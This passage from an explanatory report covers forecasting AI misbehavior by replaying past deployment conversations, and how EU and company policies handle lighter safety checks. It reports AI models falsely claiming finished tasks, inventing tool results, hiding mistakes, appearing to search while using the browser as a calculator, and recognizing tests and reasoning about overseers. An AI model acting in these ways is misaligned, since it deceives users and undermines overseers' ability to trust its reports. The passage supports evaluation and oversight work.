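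Thirty-six honest reports in a row are enough. If one report hides a mistake before then, the total number of reports needed rises to 56. A plan fixed in advance would need only 29 honest reports but would fail at the first hidden mistake, so being able to continue after one requires seven extra tasks in the best case. The developer can also give up at any time on a fix that is doing badly without weakening the guarantee.

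The guarantee covers only tasks like those in the test. If the agent starts to use new tools, the developer has to start again.

### Replaying past conversations

All of these methods need a supply of realistic cases. Williams, Sheahan and colleagues (2026), in *Predicting LLM Safety Before Release by Simulating Deployment*, took theirs from OpenAI's own records of how people use ChatGPT. The method has five steps:

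1. Sample recent conversations with the current model at random, and cut each one off after a user's message.
2. Have the new model write the next answer, under conditions as close as possible to real use.
3. Search the new answers for kinds of misbehavior that nobody has seen before.
4. Fix the instructions for an automated grader and count how often each kind of misbehavior appears. That rate is the forecast.
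5. After release, apply the same grader to real conversations with the new model and compare the rates.

The team analyzed about 1.3 million conversations with four models, from GPT-5 to GPT-5.4, after removing identifying information. The data came only from users who let OpenAI use their conversations to improve models, and excluded business accounts, programming agents and conversations with attached files.

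The researchers forecast 20 kinds of misbehavior for GPT-5.4 and registered their first forecasts on March 6, 2026, before the model's release. After the release they made the simulation more realistic, and they registered new forecasts on April 20, one day before anyone on the team looked at the outcomes. The main results use these later forecasts, which the outcomes could not have influenced but which were not made before release.

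The table gives five of the 20 results, as cases per 100,000 answers.

| Misbehavior | GPT-5.2, actual | GPT-5.4, forecast | GPT-5.4, actual |
|---|---|---|---|
| Claiming to have finished a task without doing so | 256.0 | 281.2 | 259.1 |
| Misstating or inventing the results of tools | 65.0 | 198.2 | 206.8 |
| Presenting uncertain information as certain | 244.0 | 339.0 | 246.8 |
| Presenting as true what its reasoning indicates is false | 267.7 | 127.2 | 322.3 |
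| Using the browser as a calculator while appearing to search | 11.0 | 1.7 | 35.2 |

The first two rows are close to the developer's problem, and both forecasts were within 10% of the actual rate. False statements about tools more than tripled between the two models, and the simulation predicted this almost exactly. The last row shows the worst error of the 20, a forecast that was too low by a factor of 21 and in the wrong direction.

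OpenAI's *Predicting model behavior before release by simulating deployment* (2026) reports that the median forecast was off by a factor of 1.5 across all the releases studied. If the true rate were 10 cases per 100,000, that would mean forecasting 15 or about 7. This could be accurate enough to plan monitoring but not to confirm that a rate is below a strict limit.

### Comparison with simpler forecasts

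Williams and colleagues compared the simulation with a test set that OpenAI already used for its launch decisions. The test set consists of real prompts that had made earlier models misbehave, so it measures how a model behaves under difficult conditions but not how often those conditions occur. The comparison covers nine kinds of forbidden content, such as hateful or sexual material.

In the 13 cases where the actual rate changed by a factor of at least 1.5 between one model and the next, the simulation predicted the direction correctly 12 times and the adversarial prompts 7 times. Three of the six misses by the adversarial prompts concerned extremism, where every model had a perfect score, so the prompts could not predict any change. Over all 27 cases, including those with smaller changes, the simulation was correct 20 times and the adversarial prompts 16 times.

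The adversarial prompts can also be used to forecast the rate, by fitting a line to the results of three earlier models. Three points are a weak basis for a line, and the simulation's forecasts were closer for six of the nine kinds of content in GPT-5.4. The simulation's advantage in average score was statistically significant for the April 20 forecasts (*p* = 0.006), but only just (*p* = 0.047) after the team corrected an error that had made the adversarial prompts look worse than they were. The first forecasts, made before the release, had no significant advantage (*p* = 0.13).

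The assumption that nothing would change was harder to beat. The simulation beat it for 11 of the 20 kinds of misbehavior, and its average score was no better. It did better on the 11 kinds whose rates changed by a factor of at least 1.5, beating the assumption on 8 of them. Forecasts are most useful in these cases, but a developer learns which rates have changed only after the release, so this success rate doesn't apply to forecasts in general.

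Most of the large errors came from differences between the simulation and real use. The researchers showed this by having GPT-5.4 answer its own users' conversations again and comparing the results with its original behavior. If the simulation had matched real use perfectly, the largest error would have been a factor of about 2.5 instead of 21. They suspect the main cause was a technical difference in how they ran the model, which they have since fixed.

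### Agents, rare failures and new situations

An agent is harder to replay because its next step depends on files, websites and programs that have changed since the original task. Letting an unreleased model act on live systems could also cause the harm the test is meant to predict. Williams and colleagues therefore had another language model imitate the tools. They gave this model the original record of the task, a copy of the code from that time, examples of past tool results and read-only access to some services.

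They tried this on about 120,000 programming tasks by OpenAI employees. A separate model saw one real and one simulated continuation and had to pick the real one. With a basic imitation of the tools, it picked the simulated one 11.6% of the time. With all the extra information, this rose to 49.5%, almost the 50% expected from guessing. The team also used the method to forecast the behavior of GPT-5.5 but did not compare those forecasts with what the model later did, so for agents the method has been tested for realism but not yet for accuracy.

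Outsiders can make predictions from public conversations, though less accurately. WildChat is a collection of conversations that users of older models agreed to share in 2023 and 2024. Predictions based on it were off by a factor of 2.44 on average, compared with 1.75 for those based on OpenAI's recent data. *Can public chat data predict real-world AI misalignments?* (Sheahan and Carroll, 2026) found that errors were about 37 times larger for the six kinds of misbehavior most connected with agents, including false claims about finished work. An outside auditor could therefore learn little from WildChat about concealed mistakes.

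Deployment simulation can replace some hand-written tests, but it is still a form of testing because it requires running the changed model. Developers can't use it to predict whether a fix will work before the fix exists. OpenAI estimates that it also can't measure misbehavior that occurs less than about once in 200,000 messages.

Past conversations also won't reveal behavior that depends on situations absent from them, no matter how many the developer replays. The method can find new behavior in old situations. For example, the team's automated search would have found the calculator trick before the release of GPT-5.1, the first model to use it, because people were already asking questions that prompted it. But if a new model gets access to a company's payment system, conversations from before that change can't show how it will behave there.

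The reported accuracy also depends on the grader. The same grader produced both the forecast and the actual rate, so the two can agree even when both are too low. Combining human checks on a random sample with prediction-powered inference would correct for this.

To test the flattery fix, the developer could replay past agent tasks with and without the fix and compare how often the reports hide a mistake. This would test the fix on the kinds of task that users give the agent. The developer would still have to check the reports against what the agent did.

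### Models that recognize tests

A model may behave better when it recognizes a test, so the test can miss failures that occur in real use. Williams and colleagues measured how recognizable different tests are by showing GPT-5.2 complete transcripts of its own work and asking whether each came from a test or from real use. They also searched its written reasoning for two warning signs: explicit statements that someone was testing its alignment, and any reasoning about how its overseers would judge it.

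| | Real use | Conventional alignment tests |
|---|---|---|
| Transcripts labeled as tests | 5.4% | About 99% or more |
| Reasoning mentions an alignment test | 0.018% | 1.2–26.8% |
| Reasoning about overseers | 0.12% | 62–76% |

The model labeled 5.1% of the simulated conversations as tests, nearly the same share as for real conversations. On the other two measures, the simulated rates were within a factor of 2.6 of the real ones.

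The first row measures whether the model can recognize a test when asked, which doesn't show that it noticed the test while working. The model often relied on obvious clues, such as an exam-style question or a request for a file called solution.py. Programming and mathematics tests were just as recognizable as alignment tests, but the model's reasoning on them never mentioned an alignment test. In alignment tests, such thoughts were also more likely to affect what the model did.

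A concealment test that uses invented tasks could therefore make the fix look better than it is, even if each task is a fair test of honesty. Replaying real tasks reduces this problem. Directly checking a random sample of tasks after release would show whether any of the problem remains.

### What the EU Code accepts

The EU's voluntary *Code of Practice for General-Purpose AI Models* (Samwald, Bengio and colleagues, 2025) gives the most detailed rule on when a less demanding check is enough. Companies can use the code to show that they comply with the EU's AI Act. Its safety chapter concerns only providers of the most advanced models, a group the European Commission describes as small.

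A company that follows the chapter must complete a full risk assessment before releasing such a model. The assessment must cover four named risks: help with chemical, biological, radiological or nuclear weapons, loss of control over a model, large cyberattacks, and large-scale manipulation. Hidden mistakes matter here mainly as a form of deception, which the chapter lists as a possible source of loss of control. Between full assessments, the company runs lighter tests at points it chooses in advance. These tests don't have to meet the chapter's standards for rigorous evaluation.

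A company must reassess a released model if it has reason to believe that a change has seriously undermined the case for the model's safety. Examples include new tools and further training that materially alters the model's abilities or tendencies. If the company makes such a change on purpose, it must finish the new assessment before releasing the changed model to users, but it can reuse the parts of the old assessment that still apply.

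The chapter relaxes some duties for a model that is "similarly safe or safer" than a reference model. The reference is usually one that has passed a full assessment, though models released before the Code's publication can also qualify. The company has to know the reference model well and have no other reason to doubt its safety. The new model must then meet three conditions:

- The company foresees no materially different way in which the model could cause the harm in question.
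- On relevant lightweight benchmarks, the model scores no higher than the reference, apart from a negligible margin or minor gains in ability that do not materially raise the risk.
- The company knows of no difference between the models, including in their tendencies and safeguards, that it could reasonably expect to raise the risk materially.

If a model qualifies, the company does not have to get it tested by independent outside evaluators, give outside researchers free access for monitoring, or publish a summary of its safety report. If the model qualifies for every identified risk, the company can also skip the regular six-month update. The company must still do its own evaluations before release, so the benchmark scores and the comparison replace outside testing but not all direct testing.

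Samwald and colleagues set no error rate for this comparison. They ask for a "sufficiently wide safety margin" to cover measurement errors and missing information. A separate provision on deciding whether a risk is acceptable comes closer to an accuracy requirement, because its safety margin must account for uncertainties such as the "historical accuracy of similar assessments". A company that had scored its past predictions could use that record to set the margin, but Samwald and colleagues do not ask companies to keep one.

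The second condition works better for dangerous abilities than for safety fixes. A low score on questions about making a weapon is relevant evidence. But the flattery fix could leave every ability unchanged and still make the assistant hide more mistakes. Only the third condition would then apply, and it wouldn't cover an unexpected side effect, because it is limited to differences that the company knows about and could expect to matter.

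The Code leaves room for better predictors. Its introduction states that companies may use a less advanced method if it can "conclusively" rule out a risk, and that regulators should recognize more efficient methods that companies show to be equally safe. No method of predicting whether a safety intervention will work has a strong enough record on new behaviors to meet either standard.

### What company policies accept

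OpenAI's *Frontier Governance Framework*, published in May 2026, describes how the company meets the Code and a similar law in California. Before release, each covered model takes a set of automated tests that OpenAI calls proxies, because they only approximate whether a model has reached a more dangerous level of ability. OpenAI decides in advance which scores would indicate that it has. A low score can help rule the danger out, while a high one leads OpenAI to gather further evidence, such as the results of attacks by human experts. The final decision is an overall judgment. The framework gives no false-pass rate for the proxies, but OpenAI has treated models as having crossed a threshold when it couldn't rule that out.

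After release, OpenAI may run lighter tests when it updates a model or has reason to believe the risk has changed. It skips the six-month update of a model's safety report if the model's capabilities have not materially changed. The Code's exemption is narrower because it also requires that the model's tendencies and access to tools have not changed. A fix for flattery changes a tendency but may not change capabilities, so it could qualify for OpenAI's exemption but not the Code's. OpenAI separately promises an update whenever it has reason to think a model's risks are no longer acceptable, but this depends on OpenAI noticing the problem.

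Anthropic relies even more on its own judgment of what has changed. Under version 3.4 of its *Responsible Scaling Policy* (2026), in force since July, the company publishes a report every three to six months on the catastrophic risks of all its released models. A new model needs its own published analysis before the next report only if Anthropic decides that it is "significantly more capable" than every model it has already analyzed. The company expects to assess similar models as a group, and it must justify the grouping. The earlier analysis of a similar model therefore replaces a separate analysis of the new one. The policy doesn't specify a test for deciding whether two models are similar enough, or how often that decision may be wrong.

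The February 2025 version of Google DeepMind's *Frontier Safety Framework* uses screening tests called early warning evaluations. Each has an alert threshold meant to give a warning before a model reaches a dangerous level of ability. A low threshold makes false passes less likely but leads to more false alarms, and this version does not set an acceptable rate for either.

These policies all concern severe harms, so none of them would require a company to test for ordinary concealed mistakes before shipping the flattery fix. Even for severe harms, someone first has to decide whether a change is "material" or a model "significantly more capable", and that decision is a prediction about tests that nobody has run. Companies could score these decisions like any other predictions, by recording each one and fully testing a random share of the changes they judged minor.
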